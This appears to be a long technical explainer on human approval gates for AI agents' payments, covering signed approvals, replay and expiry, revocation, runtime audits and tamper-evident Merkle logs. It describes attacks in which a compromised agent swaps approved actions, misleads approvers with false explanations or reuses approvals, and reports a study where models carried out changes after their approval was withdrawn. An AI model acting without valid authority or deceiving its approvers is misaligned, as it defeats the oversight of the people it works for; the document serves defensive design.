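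The specification is one person's proposal. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Schrock's entry on the task force's website lists it as an individual draft without a publication stream, so "Standards Track" on its first page reflects only the author's intention. Version 12 appeared on 16 August 2026 and expires on 17 February 2027. In version 11, from a week earlier, the approver signs a structure that includes the fields below. The right-hand column applies them to the supplier payment.

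| Field | Contents | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action hash | Digest of the canonical action | Use of the approval for a different payment |
| Policy hash | Digest of the exact version of the company's approval rules | An approval from before the company tightened its rules counting under the new ones |
| Audience | Address of the system that should accept the approval | An approval meant for a subsidiary's payment system working in the parent company's |
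| Nonce | At least 128 random bits, different for each approver | Reuse of a signature |
| Authorization instance | Random value shared by all approvers of one request | Signatures from two separate requests passing as two approvals of one |
| Issue and expiry times | 15 minutes apart in the draft's example | Use of the approval long after circumstances have changed |
| Display hash (optional) | Digest of what the signing program prepared for display | A mismatch between card and payment that nobody can detect afterwards |

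Several of these fields only help if the receiving system checks them strictly. It has to compare the audience with an address in its own settings, because otherwise whoever presents the approval could supply a matching address. For the same reason, neither the presenter nor the service that collects the signatures may choose the authorization instance. The draft is still young. Version 10 mentioned an audience in its abstract but left it out of the example of what approvers sign, and Schrock added it in version 11.

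A company that requires the display hash can later recompute the card's text from the signed action, hash it, and compare the result with the display hash. A match shows that trusted evidence connects that text to that payment, but not that the text reached the screen or that anybody read it.

The draft also lets the agent explain its request. The agent can choose one of six reasons, such as "irreversibility" or "novelty", and add up to 280 characters. The approver's signature covers this explanation, so the agent's owner can't change it afterwards. The card must present it as an unverified claim, and the policy must never relax a check because of it. Otherwise an agent could learn what to write to get weaker checks. Refusals are signed too, so they are as attributable as approvals.

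Long-lived receipts raise a privacy problem because anyone who receives one can read the payment details. Schrock therefore allows a salted hash to replace a sensitive value such as an account number. The salt is random data added to the number before hashing, which stops a reader from finding the number by hashing every possible one. The executing system must be able to recompute the hash, and the manager's card still needs the real number.

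Schrock treats the receipt as evidence and leaves the decision to the system that receives it. A valid signature can't override the company's current rules. If the system's policy requires checking that the manager's key is still valid and the system can't find out, it must treat the result as undetermined. There is less evidence for the format than its level of detail suggests. Version 11's check before execution has one reference program, with 27 test cases from the same code repository, and Schrock lists three mandatory rules that the reference implementation doesn't yet carry out. For now, the draft is most useful as a checklist of what an approver's signature should cover.

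### Who decides which keys count?

Checking a signature requires a list of public keys and their owners. If an agent could add its own key to the list under the finance manager's name, its signatures would pass every check described so far. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway therefore requires anyone registering a first passkey to have a one-time token, which is sent by a route the agent cannot access.

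The company operating the approval service can't forge the manager's signature, but if it alone controls the list of approvers' keys, it can enrol its own key under her name. Schrock describes this as "relocating the forgery rather than preventing it". The draft has the customer's organisation sign the list with its own key. If the operator manages the list, an administrator or several existing approvers must countersign each new entry. If only the operator has signed the list, an outside checker should treat it as the operator's own claim, however good the individual signatures are.

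The same caution applies to where the private key is stored. The draft recommends storing it in the protected hardware of a phone or security key, and accepts storage in ordinary software with lower assurance. Some older systems keep the key on the operator's server and sign on the approver's behalf after a login. In those systems, the signature proves only that the operator claims she approved, which leaves an auditor with the same problem as a shared secret.

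Many consumer passkeys synchronise between a person's devices through a cloud account, so the manager's phone key may also exist on the laptop where her agent runs. The draft advises organisations to record, at enrolment, the device's evidence that the key can't leave its hardware. Replacing the key from a lost phone requires equal care. If a help desk enrols a new key after an urgent call, an attacker posing as the manager could sign approvals without breaking the cryptography.

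### ADR 0030, SUDP and CIBA

Other designs tie approvals to exact actions in similar ways. They differ mainly in what an outsider can check and who ends up with usable credentials.

Microsoft's ADR 0030 is an architecture decision record, a document that sets out a software team's design choice. The Agent Governance Toolkit project accepted it on 11 June 2026. Kodathala and colleagues describe an approval under ADR 0030 as covering a digest of the whole action, working only once and failing closed, meaning that any doubt leads to refusal. They add that a language model's output can't replace a human approval. They ran their attacks against the implementation and judged it the strongest third-party design they tested. When they changed an action after approval, the toolkit detected that the digest was different and refused the action. Microsoft's general description of the toolkit also lists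 approval workflows with quorum logic, or rules that require several approvers.

ADR 0030, however, doesn't require the approver to sign the action. The gate records her approval, and the surrounding system has to verify her identity and check that her confirmation came from somewhere the agent can't reach. This is acceptable for a company that trusts its own records, but a supplier in a dispute with that company would have to trust those records too.

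Yu and colleagues start from a different problem. An agent that holds a password or an access key can leak it, and they cite an audit that found exploitable, persistent leaks in 520 of 17,022 add-ons for agents. In their protocol the agent only proposes an operation. A separate custodian stores the credential in encrypted form, checks the approval and uses the credential itself. The approver's device signs

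β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

where o is the canonical operation, H is a hash function, r is a random value that the custodian issues for one use, and ‖ joins the parts. The custodian discards r after any attempt, even a failed one.

This works like the gateway above, except that the passkey also produces a secret in the same gesture. The approver's device derives a decryption key from that secret and sends it to the custodian with the approval. The custodian can't open the stored bank credential without this key, so a bug that skipped the signature check would not be enough to make a payment, and a thief who copied the custodian's database would have only encrypted data. However, the approval itself becomes sensitive, because anyone who intercepted the decryption key and also had the stored data could open the credential. The message therefore needs protection all the way from the approver to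 the custodian.

The protocol also handles batches better than the European payment rules, which tie a code only to the total and the list of payees. The signature can cover the hash of an ordered list of operations, including every amount and account number, and the approver's device has to display the complete list.

The "authorizer" in SUDP is a role that another AI agent with delegated authority may fill. An SUDP approval therefore shows that the holder of an enrolled key agreed, and a company that needs a person's approval has to ensure through enrolment that a person holds the key. An approval can also permit unlimited uses until it expires, which suits reading an inbox but not paying suppliers. Yu and colleagues argue for six of their seven security properties under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, protecting the credential while it is unencrypted in the custodian's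 memory, requires special hardware.

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a 2021 OpenID Foundation specification, was designed for logins. An application asks an authorisation server to contact the user on a separate device, and the server issues an access token once the user agrees. Rich authorization requests, a companion standard from 2023, let the application specify the exact action it is requesting, such as paying 48,200 euros to a particular account. Kodathala and colleagues note that companies already use the two together for agents.

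In CIBA, the approver's agreement produces a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. The approver does not sign the payment, and the details on her screen come from the application that requested approval. If that application is the agent's backend, a compromised agent may be able to influence those details. Yu and colleagues also object that the requester receives the token and can reuse it within its limits. CIBA is a reasonable choice where the company already runs an authorisation server, trusts it and has the payment system compare each request with the details in the token. It is not enough when someone outside the company needs proof of what the approver agreed to.

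### What the Tamarin analysis proved

Kodathala and colleagues modelled their gateway in Tamarin, the protocol-checking program mentioned earlier, to find out what it guarantees. In their model, the attacker controls the agent. The attacker chooses every tool call and explanation, sees every passkey signature and everything the gateway returns, and can send any message. Tamarin then tries to prove a statement, called a lemma, for any number of simultaneous approvals, or to find a sequence of messages that violates it.

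They checked 53 lemmas on seven models: the gateway, four weaker designs and two deliberately damaged versions. All 53 gave the expected result, but for the weaker designs that result was often an attack, so not all 53 are proofs of security. The gateway's guarantees depend on up to three assumptions.

- The approver decides from the trusted fields of the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
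- Enrolment is closed, so only the holder of the device can register a person's first key.
- The approval page is honest, meaning that it shows the action whose challenge it passes to the passkey.

The proof that an approval leads to at most one execution needs none of the three assumptions. Closed enrolment alone is enough to prove that every action that runs has a signature over its digest from the approver's device, and that an outsider with the public key will accept only what the device signed. All three are needed to prove what a company cares about most, that the person approved the action that ran.

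When the assumptions were removed one at a time, Tamarin found the expected attack each time. If the approver relies on the agent's explanation, the agent can write "send 5 to alice" for a payment of 500 to someone else, and her signature is then valid for the payment of 500. One of the weaker designs always fails this way. The agent writes the card and the phone signs the correct digest, but the person has agreed to a different action.

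The analysis treats hashes and signatures as unbreakable and covers a model of the gateway, not its 5,600 lines of Python. It also leaves out the free-text fields that a standing permission may keep open. Schrock also has a Tamarin model, in which ten statements hold for a rule requiring exactly two approvers, but that model doesn't cover how passkeys work internally. Neither analysis can test the first of the three assumptions, that a real finance manager will read the trusted fields.

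### A passkey doesn't display what it signs

A company can enforce closed enrolment through its own procedures, but an ordinary passkey can't ensure that the web page shows the payment being signed. The phone's protected hardware receives the challenge as a string of bytes and signs it after a fingerprint check, without interpreting the bytes as a payment. The hardware has no screen of its own, so the manager sees only what the web page shows her. Displaying the challenge wouldn't help, because she can't recognise a supplier from a hash.

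The browser gives some protection by including the page's address in the signed data, so the gate can reject a signature that the manager made on another website. This check doesn't detect changes to the gate's own page. An attacker or a dishonest employee who altered that page could show the manager a harmless payment while sending the passkey the challenge for a different one. The executor would then make the payment she signed, not the one she saw, and the receipt would still verify. The chipTAN generator is better in this one respect because it has its own display.

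Schrock calls a false card, one that doesn't match the data being signed, the gravest risk in the protocol and requires stronger measures against it for larger payments. For every payment, the signing program must compose the card from the exact data that it hashes. For high-value payments, the company's policy must also fix the card's layout, so that the policy hash covers it. Above a threshold that the company sets, the amount and the payee's details must also appear on a second display that the operator of the approval service doesn't control. These measures make a false card harder to produce and easier to discover, but without a trusted display the signature can't rule one out. The gateway of Kodathala and colleagues has the same weakness, which they list as a trust assumption. The agent can't exploit it, because the gateway denies the agent access to the approval page.

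### What the signature shows about the person

The signed data contains one flag for whether someone physically touched the device and another for whether the user was verified. Requiring a touch stops malicious software from using the key silently, but anyone holding the device could provide that touch.

Verification means that the phone accepted a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. The phone does the comparison and reports only a successful result to the gate. The mark is the same whichever method was used, and a colleague who knows the PIN or a family member whose fingerprint is on the phone produces the same mark as the manager. Schrock requires verification for every approval with a hardware key. An approval gate for payments should do the same, because if a touch were enough, a thief could approve payments with an unlocked phone.

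Neither mark proves liveness, meaning that the sensor examined a living person rather than a photograph, a mask or a recording. Phones have their own defences against such copies, but the signature doesn't include the results of those checks. A product that adds a face scan with a liveness test, or that promises proof of "human presence", can strengthen this part of the evidence. A company might consider one if it fears that someone will use a stolen phone or impersonate the manager at enrolment. The product adds evidence about the payment only if it also binds the scan to the action digest, and a live manager can still approve the wrong account.

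Intent is harder to establish. A tap on "approve" below a correct card is good evidence that the manager meant to approve that payment. The evidence is weaker if she was clearing a queue of twenty requests, and a signature made under threat looks the same as a voluntary one. Schrock requires approvers to be different from one another and from the initiator, which prevents an agent from approving its own action. Two enrolled people can collude, though, and one person with two enrolled identities can act as both. The receipt still records whose keys were used.

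A signature does not prove that the approver understood the action. Schrock suggests indirect signs of understanding: how long approvers take, how often they refuse, and whether they notice deliberate mismatches in drills they have agreed to. A manager who signs every payment within a second has probably not compared the account numbers, even though each signature is valid.

### Does the approver need a second device?

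Approving on a phone is slower than clicking in a window on the computer already in use. Kodathala and colleagues measured what the phone adds by comparing their full design with a confirmation window on the agent's own machine. Trusted software filled in that window from the canonical action, and approval involved no second device or signature.

The phone itself made no measurable difference. The two designs had the same results in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver, and in all of the AgentDojo tests. The remaining three differed only because the phone version offered standing permissions. These helped an approver who read the cards but sometimes missed a changed recipient, because the gateway enforced the permission's limits. With a careless approver, however, they raised the attack's success rate from 30 to 70 per cent, because each "allow similar" also covered later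 payments.

The result is weaker evidence against the phone than it seems. The simulated attacks took over the agent but never its machine's display, so the test's design made the window as trustworthy as the phone. The paper acknowledges this and bases its case for the phone on two other arguments. An attacker who controls the machine can tamper with both the window and the decision. Someone outside the company may also later want proof of the approval, which the window doesn't provide.

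The risk from a compromised machine depends on where the agent runs. If the agent has permission to execute commands on the manager's laptop, it may be able to alter the approval window or press its button, so approving on a phone is well worth the inconvenience. If the invoice agent runs on a supplier's servers and has no access to her laptop, it already can't tamper with a window there.

The need to prove an approval to an outsider is a stronger reason to require a signature than to require a phone, because a passkey in the laptop's security chip also produces a signature that an auditor can check. But if the agent might have controlled the laptop's screen, the auditor will doubt that the manager saw the payment she signed. Using a separate phone removes that doubt.

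It doesn't remove the doubt about whether the approval page is accurate, because the same gate generates the page for either device. Schrock's second display addresses this by showing content from a party other than the gate. For the supplier payment, the bank's own app could show the manager the account number that the bank is about to credit, even on the phone she has just used to sign.

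## What can go wrong between approval and execution?

The finance manager signs at 14:07. The executor may send the payment to the bank a second later, that evening, or on Friday when the invoice falls due, and her signature verifies in each case. Four things can go wrong between her signing and the executor sending the payment.

- The action changes. Someone or something alters the account number or the amount after she has approved the payment.
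- The executor uses the approval twice, and the supplier receives 96,400 euros.
- The executor uses the approval too late, when the reason for the payment has gone.
- The world changes while the action stays the same. The payment still matches what she signed, character for character, but she has since withdrawn her approval, or the supplier has reported that the account isn't theirs.

Binding deals with the first failure, because a changed payment no longer matches the signed action digest. Kodathala and colleagues simulated four kinds of attack that begin after approval: changing the parameters, reusing the approval, stretching a standing permission to a new recipient, and redirecting a file link. All four succeeded in every trial when the approval covered only the agent's session, and in none against the full gateway. This result follows almost directly from the design. The simulations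 used 20 trials of one scripted technique per case and didn't include a lost bank reply or a withdrawn approval.

Deployed products have had such failures too. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, all since fixed, in which an agent product carried out something the approval did not cover. In twelve of them, nothing changed between approval and execution, but the approval was too vague or named something else. In the other five, the approval still applied after something changed, such as the content of an approved script or the operator's policy. Thirteen of the 17 concern a single product, OpenClaw, so the collection does not show how common these failures are.

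### Marking an approval as used

Suppose a network fault makes the agent send its approval identifier twice, and two copies of the executor each receive one. Both look up the approval and find it unused, so both pay and then mark it as used. The company has paid twice, even though each copy followed the rule.

Consumption prevents this only if checking and marking are one atomic step, meaning a step that nothing can interrupt or divide. The executor asks the database to change the approval from "approved" to "used" on condition that it is still "approved". The database lets one copy succeed and tells the other that the approval has gone. Only the copy that succeeded may pay. An approval can therefore move in these ways and no others:

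- requested → approved → used
- requested → refused
- requested → expired
- approved → expired

The states "used", "refused" and "expired" are final. Schrock's receipt draft has the same states under slightly different names, plus one for a payment that some of its approvers have not yet approved.

The guarantee covers only systems that share the database. If a parent company and its subsidiary keep separate records, each could accept the same approval once, which is one reason for the signed audience field. For the same reason, an auditor who checks a receipt offline can't tell whether another system has used the approval. *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*, a second draft by the same author (Schrock, 2026), adds that a list of used approvals in one server's memory is not enough when several servers can make the payment. If the database is unreachable or returns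 an ambiguous answer, the executor has to refuse.

### When the bank's answer never arrives

The executor can crash between marking an approval as used and sending the payment. If it sends the payment first, a crash can leave the approval looking unused, so the payment could be sent again. Marking the approval first is safer. A crash may then leave the payment unsent, but a late payment is usually easier to fix than a double one. Schrock's second draft requires this order, and also requires the executor to record that it is about to send the payment before anything reaches the bank.

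Take the supplier payment again.

1. At 14:07:10 the executor marks the approval as used and saves the note.
2. At 14:07:11 it sends the payment, and the bank accepts it.
3. At 14:07:12 the executor crashes, before it has recorded the bank's reply.
4. At 14:09 it restarts and finds the note, with nothing after it.

After a timeout or a broken connection, the executor can't tell whether the bank received the payment, because the fault may have stopped either the request or the bank's reply. Schrock's draft therefore allows three outcomes, executed, failed and indeterminate, and requires "indeterminate" in this case. It allows "failed" only when there is authoritative evidence that the bank did not pay.

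A blind retry, which sends the payment again without checking whether the first attempt went through, would in this case transfer another 48,200 euros. An idempotency key makes a retry safe if the bank supports it. The key is a unique label that the executor creates before its first attempt, saves, and sends with the payment. The bank stores the label with the result. When a request arrives with a label the bank has already stored, it returns the stored result without moving any money. In *AID-Guard*, a protocol for carrying an approval through to a known outcome, Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) also want the bank to tie the label to the exact content of the request, so that the same label with a different account number produces an error. The protection lasts only as long as the bank keeps the label.

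Asking the manager to approve the payment again removes this protection, even though it seems careful. Her new approval starts a new request with a new label, and the bank has no reason to connect it to the first. If the first payment went through or is just slow, the supplier is paid twice, and the company has a valid signature for each payment. The manager can't prevent this, because she doesn't know what happened at the bank either.

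The company needs to ask the bank instead. In this step, called reconciliation, the executor compares its own record with the bank's. Under Schrock's rules, the answer must come from the bank over an authenticated connection and match the original payment in every relevant detail. An agent's assurance that the payment failed is not enough. If the bank's answer is missing, out of date or contradictory, the outcome remains unknown and nobody may retry the payment.

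Even a provider's reply that it has no such payment can be misleading, because the first request may still be on its way. Tong and colleagues require a "delivery fence" before any replacement, meaning that the provider permanently cancels the original request and will reject it if it arrives late. Stopping the retry in the company's own software isn't enough, because that software can't recall a request already in transit. If a provider offers neither a delivery fence nor a lasting record of results, their system doesn't retry automatically or issue a replacement.

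The two designs differ on what happens after the bank confirms that it didn't pay. Tong and colleagues allow one replacement under the original approval, since it is for exactly the same action and takes over the same single use. Schrock never restores a used approval, and treats a further attempt as a new action that has to meet the company's policy from the start. Schrock's stricter rule seems better for a payment as large as this one. Lost replies should be rare, another fingerprint takes seconds, and by then the manager may have learned something new about the account.

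Tong and colleagues tested their protocol in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company, where no real money moves. All 210 trials of normal handling, which included repeated, conflicting and duplicate requests, ended as the researchers had specified in advance. In 30 further trials, Stripe cancelled an existing payment, rejected a later attempt to confirm it, and accepted one replacement. In ten more, the researchers crashed the system just after the cancellation, and it refused a replacement until it had looked up the result. They also sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same moment 30 times, but the cancellation took effect first every time, so these trials didn't show what happens when the payment goes through first. The protocol is a prototype on a trusted machine. A bank whose transfers can't be cancelled would not meet its conditions for a replacement.

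### How long should an approval last?

In an example from Schrock's receipt draft, the approver has 15 minutes to act. The approver signs 3 minutes 35 seconds after the request goes out, and the executor uses the approval 22 seconds later. Cloudflare's approvals can stay open for months, and its sample expense workflow gives people seven days. The accompanying code sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24 hours.

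These periods are hard to compare because they limit different things. Cloudflare gives approvers seven days to decide, and the workflow continues once somebody has decided. Schrock's 15 minutes cover both the decision and the execution, so the longer an approver takes to sign, the less time the executor has. If the approver signs after 14 minutes, the executor has one minute left.

A gate can set separate time limits for requests and approvals. An unanswered request permits nothing, so it can stay open as long as people need, provided that the gate refreshes the card when the manager opens it. An unused approval can still authorize the action, and for an ordinary payment a few minutes should be enough. If an action has to wait, such as a payment due on Friday or a server change planned for the night, the gate can include the execution date in the canonical action. The manager then signs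 the date too, and the short approval window opens only on that day.

A long wait for approval can also make earlier checks out of date. Cloudflare's sample workflow validates an expense, waits for approval and then processes it without validating it again. This is harmless in the sample, which checks only that the amount is above zero. But a company that checked the account balance at the same point could rely on a figure from last week.

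An expiry time is a crude measure of whether an approval still makes sense. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission can outlive its task or run out halfway through it. Shorter limits also mean more requests, and people who tire of approving them grant broad permissions to make them stop. In the opinion article *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky prefers a narrow permission that lasts five minutes to one that lasts all afternoon. His own example shows that even five minutes can be too long. An employee approves a purchase of machinery, and two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping address. The approval has not expired, so only binding it to the details of the purchase catches the change.

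### What should the executor check again?

A manager may withdraw an approval a minute after giving it. If the action hasn't changed, neither binding nor a short window helps. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, an agent prepares to install a new version of a program, and then the owner revokes the only approval. The program and its destination are the same as before, so a service that checks only whether those have changed installs the program and reports success.

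He proposes that the service check the justification for an action when the action takes effect. A justification has up to five parts. The table shows how they apply to the supplier payment.

| Part | Question | For the supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Is there a live approval for this exact action? | The manager hasn't withdrawn her approval |
| Premises | Are the facts behind the approval still true? | The supplier's account details are the same as when she saw the card |
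| Dependencies | Have the earlier steps finished? | A second approver has signed, if the policy requires one |
| Binding | Is this the action that the approval names? | The digest matches |
| Eligibility | May this route still carry out the action? | Nobody has cancelled the payment run |

A single approval must meet all the conditions for execution. Suppose somebody approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and somebody approves a change to that version but later withdraws the approval. A system that checks each condition separately could let the change through because the first approval is still live and the second is for the current version, even though no live approval covers version 8.

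The choice of premises depends on what the approver relied on. Schrock's second draft lists exchange rates, payment destinations, a provider's default settings and the company's policy among the facts that can alter an action's effect after approval. A saved plan for a configuration change can go stale in the same way. For the supplier payment, the executor should compare the account number with the supplier's current record and look for another payment of the same invoice, since two separate approvals could each be valid. The balance changes all day, so the executor should check only that enough money is left. For a payment in another currency, the manager could approve a maximum cost in euros, and the executor would stop if the exchange rate had pushed the cost above that limit.

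A version number reduces many of these checks to a single comparison. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), each change to the state of someone's authority raises a counter by one. An authorisation records the counter's value when it is issued, and the enforcement point rejects it if the value has since changed. The counter doesn't record what changed, so raising the manager's spending limit could void her pending approvals just as lowering it would. When an approval is voided, the system can ask for a new decision under the current rules, though this request will occasionally be unnecessary.

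The system has to check the approval in the same atomic step as the action, or a shorter gap remains. This is possible when one database holds both the approval and the thing to be changed. It is harder for a payment, because the company holds the approval and the bank holds the money. For such cases, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use pass for one exact action. If the reservation lasts 30 seconds and each clock is at most one second off, the other service can use it no later than 32 seconds after issue. Withdrawing the approval during that time doesn't cancel the reservation. Similarly, in *AID-Guard*, withdrawing the approval stops a payment only if the system hasn't yet committed to sending it.

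Withdrawing an agent's authority is even harder when the agent has handed parts of its task to other agents. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol that must account for all work under the withdrawn authority before certifying that the authority has ended. Work that a second, independent approval also covers may continue.

Even a capable agent may not notice by itself that an approval no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro tested five models that were instructed to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In 36 runs per model, an owner withdrew the approval or changed another relevant fact midway. Without an alert, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When a notice arrived with the result of the preceding step, the figures fell to one and zero. Two smaller models still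 went ahead in 10 and 15 runs with a notice, though the weaker one had often sent its request before the notice could reach it. When the agents received no notice but could look up the status, GPT-5.6 Sol usually did so, and it wrongly went ahead in only two runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still wrongly went ahead in 22.

The agent couldn't have seen some of the silent changes, so these numbers don't measure carelessness alone, but they do show that the executor can't leave the check to the agent. The protected services in the same study let no unauthorised change through, a result guaranteed by the study's design because they enforced the same rule that the study used for scoring. The extra check took less than a millisecond on average in the timing tests.

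### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Many developers use the approval step that comes with an agent runtime, the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes. They wrote a test program for each and ran nine with a simple stand-in for the AI model, so that the results wouldn't depend on a model's behaviour. The tenth, OpenClaw, needs a real model, so they read its released code instead. One of the ten has no approval step, and two have two approval mechanisms each. The audit leaves out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, which are proprietary.

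One study tested whether approvals were bound to specific actions by approving one action and then trying to make the runtime carry out another. Changes by the approver did not count, since the approver is entitled to make them. A mechanism passed if neither a program that can resume the paused run nor one that can write to the run's stored data could swap the action. Eight mechanisms could be tested this way.

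| Result | Number | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 3 | OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval for running code, the Python software for the Model Context Protocol |
| Partial: protected against a resuming program only | 1 | Google ADK |
| Failed | 4 | LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI, CrewAI's check before tool calls (low severity) |

The failures all happen because the runtime doesn't keep its own fixed copy of the approved action, and carries out whatever parameters it finds when it resumes. Executing a stored canonical copy would remove the problem. Santos-Grueiro, who examined an overlapping set of products, found that LangChain's approval software and the OpenHands toolkit also don't recheck the approval or outside facts when the tool runs.

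In five mechanisms, including the one in the OpenAI Agents SDK, restoring an earlier state of the run let a single-use approval take effect a second time. These runtimes record the approval's use in the run's own saved state, so an older copy still shows it as unused. This can happen without an attacker, for example when an operator restores a backup after a crash. A gate avoids the problem by recording each use in a separate database that nobody rolls back with the run. The approval steps in CrewAI and AutoGen passed this test because they request approval again for every call.

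None of the runtimes produces a record that an outsider could verify, because they store an approval as an unsigned mark in the run's data, and anyone who can write to that data could have set it. This finding comes from reading the software's interfaces, not from a test.

The audit describes what developers get by default. A team can close several of the gaps by storing approvals separately with a nonce and by letting only a trusted service resume a run. The findings will also age quickly. The audit ran the same test on three releases of Agno, starting with the last one that an earlier report had listed as affected by swapped actions. The swap still worked in both later releases. Simply repeating an approved call made it run twice in the two older releases, but not in the newest. A company should therefore test the version it uses and retest after an update.

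### Form mode and URL mode in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A program called an MCP server offers the tools and can pause during a call to ask the user something, a feature called elicitation. Developers can use this pause as an approval step, and the user is expected to answer within minutes, according to Cloudflare's documentation. Elicitation has two modes. In form mode, the agent's software shows the user a form and returns the answer to the server. In URL mode, the user opens a separate web page, for example to authorise a payment.

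MCP passed the binding test because the parameters stay on the server, where the agent can't swap them during the pause. But in form mode, the user's answer doesn't refer to those parameters. The server sends the user a free-text message, and nothing forces it to describe the action. In a test by Kodathala and colleagues, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical approval requests, and the server carried out each payment after the user accepted. The answer also travels through the agent's software, so form mode doesn't make approval independent of the agent.

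The MCP specification directs sensitive interactions to URL mode, and payments should always use it. A separate page keeps the question and the answer away from the agent's software, provided that the agent doesn't control the browser. The page must still meet the other requirements for a gate, because a page that shows only "Continue?" would be no better than the form.

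## How can an approval record be shown to be unaltered?

An approval is usually recorded as a database row with a name, a time and the word "approved". Schrock describes the typical case as a click in a workflow tool, stored where the operator of the approval system can edit it. The unsigned marks that agent runtimes keep are no better. Such a record is good enough until someone disputes it. Suppose the 48,200 euros went to a fraudster's account. The finance manager says she refused the payment, the auditor wants to know whether an administrator added her approval afterwards, and the bank wants proof that anyone at the company approved the payment. The company's only evidence is a record that its own staff could have changed.

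A manager's signature on an approval is partial evidence that the record is unaltered, because nobody without the manager's key could have produced it. But it protects only that approval. If the manager refused the payment on Monday and approved it on Tuesday after the agent asked again, someone could delete the refusal and the approval would still verify. Deletions can be detected only if the entries in the record depend on one another.

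### Hash chains and keyed chains

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ entryᵢ)

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses such a chain in a gateway that checks who is behind an agent's tool call and what that person may do. If someone deletes a recorded refusal, the next entry no longer matches the one before it. The gateway recomputes the chain from the start and reports where it first breaks and whether the cause is a missing entry number, a wrong previous hash or altered content.

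The hash function is public, though, so anyone who can write to the database can change the refusal and recompute every hash from that entry onwards. A laptop can do this for a million entries in seconds, and the new chain is consistent. An auditor can detect the change only if someone has kept a copy of one of the original hashes it replaced elsewhere. Kodathala acknowledges this and lets operators store the latest hash outside the gateway, for example in cloud storage that blocks overwriting.

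A keyed chain uses a shared-key authentication code instead of a plain hash, so rewriting it requires a secret key. This stops an administrator who can edit the database but can't read the key. The people who run the gate can still rewrite the chain because the gate needs the key for every new entry, and so can an intruder who takes over the gate. Schneier and Kelsey described a method that needs little computation and prevents such an intruder from changing earlier entries undetected. Methods of this kind typically replace the key after each entry with a one-way hash of itself and erase the old key. The intruder then finds only the key for future entries, while a trusted party elsewhere keeps the first key and can check the whole chain.

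This protects a log whose keeper was honest until the break-in. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the keeper may be dishonest from the first entry. That assumption is better for an approval record, because the company that keeps the log may be a party to a dispute over an approval.

### An inclusion proof with eight entries

To check one approval in a hash chain, an auditor has to follow the chain from that entry to the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach estimate that this could take 800 megabytes of data for a log with 80 million entries. Their prototype used a tree instead and needed 3 kilobytes for the same proof.

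A Merkle tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, is left. For eight entries, numbered from 0, the tree looks like this:

```
                    R
            /               \
          Q03               Q47
        /     \           /     \
      P01     P23       P45     P67
      / \     / \       / \     / \
     L0 L1   L2 L3     L4 L5   L6 L7
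```

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives exact rules for such a tree. A leaf is H(00 ‖ entry), and every node above it is H(01 ‖ left ‖ right). The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

Suppose the manager's approval is entry 5. The auditor has the entry and a trustworthy copy of the root R. The company sends three more hashes, L4, P67 and Q03, and the auditor computes:

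1. L5 = H(00 ‖ entry 5)
2. P45 = H(01 ‖ L4 ‖ L5)
3. Q47 = H(01 ‖ P45 ‖ P67)
4. R = H(01 ‖ Q03 ‖ Q47)

If the last result equals the trusted root, this exact approval is in the log. Changing a single digit in the account number would change L5 and every hash above it. The company couldn't hide the change by sending different values for the other three hashes, because it would need to find a second input with the same hash. The auditor uses the entry's number to determine which side each hash belongs on.

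The proof consists of three 32-byte hashes, or 96 bytes. Doubling the log adds one hash, so a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Because the proof contains only hashes, the bank can check the supplier payment without seeing the company's other payments. Crosby and Wallach added 1,750 signed entries per second on one processor core, far more than a finance department would approve.

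Schrock requires checking programs to refuse a proof that contains no hashes unless the log has exactly one entry. Without this rule, a program given an empty proof would only compare the entry's hash with the root, so a forger could pass the check by presenting that hash as the root of a supposedly larger log.

### Did the log only grow?

An inclusion proof shows only that an entry is in the tree with a given root. To check that last week's entries are unaltered in today's log, the auditor needs a consistency proof, which shows that the newer tree begins with all the entries of the older one, in the same order.

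Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The company sends P45, P67 and Q03. The auditor checks that H(01 ‖ Q03 ‖ P45) equals the old root and that H(01 ‖ Q03 ‖ H(01 ‖ P45 ‖ P67)) equals the new one. Both calculations use the same Q03 and P45, and changing any of the first six entries would change one of these hashes. If both results match, nobody has removed the refusal or replaced the approval since the auditor saved the old root. By the formula of Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof for 1,048,576 entries needs at most 21 hashes.

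These proofs are useful only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach say that a log isn't tamper-evident if its keeper knows that some root will go unchecked. At least one auditor has to check each root, though not every auditor has to check them all. A company that installs a Merkle tree but never runs the checks has gained very little over the editable database.

### Witnesses and published checkpoints

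A dishonest company could keep two trees, showing the manager one that includes Monday's refusal and the bank one that omits it. Each tree is extended correctly, so all its proofs verify. Laurie and colleagues concede that their auditing mechanisms don't prevent this, and that clients therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

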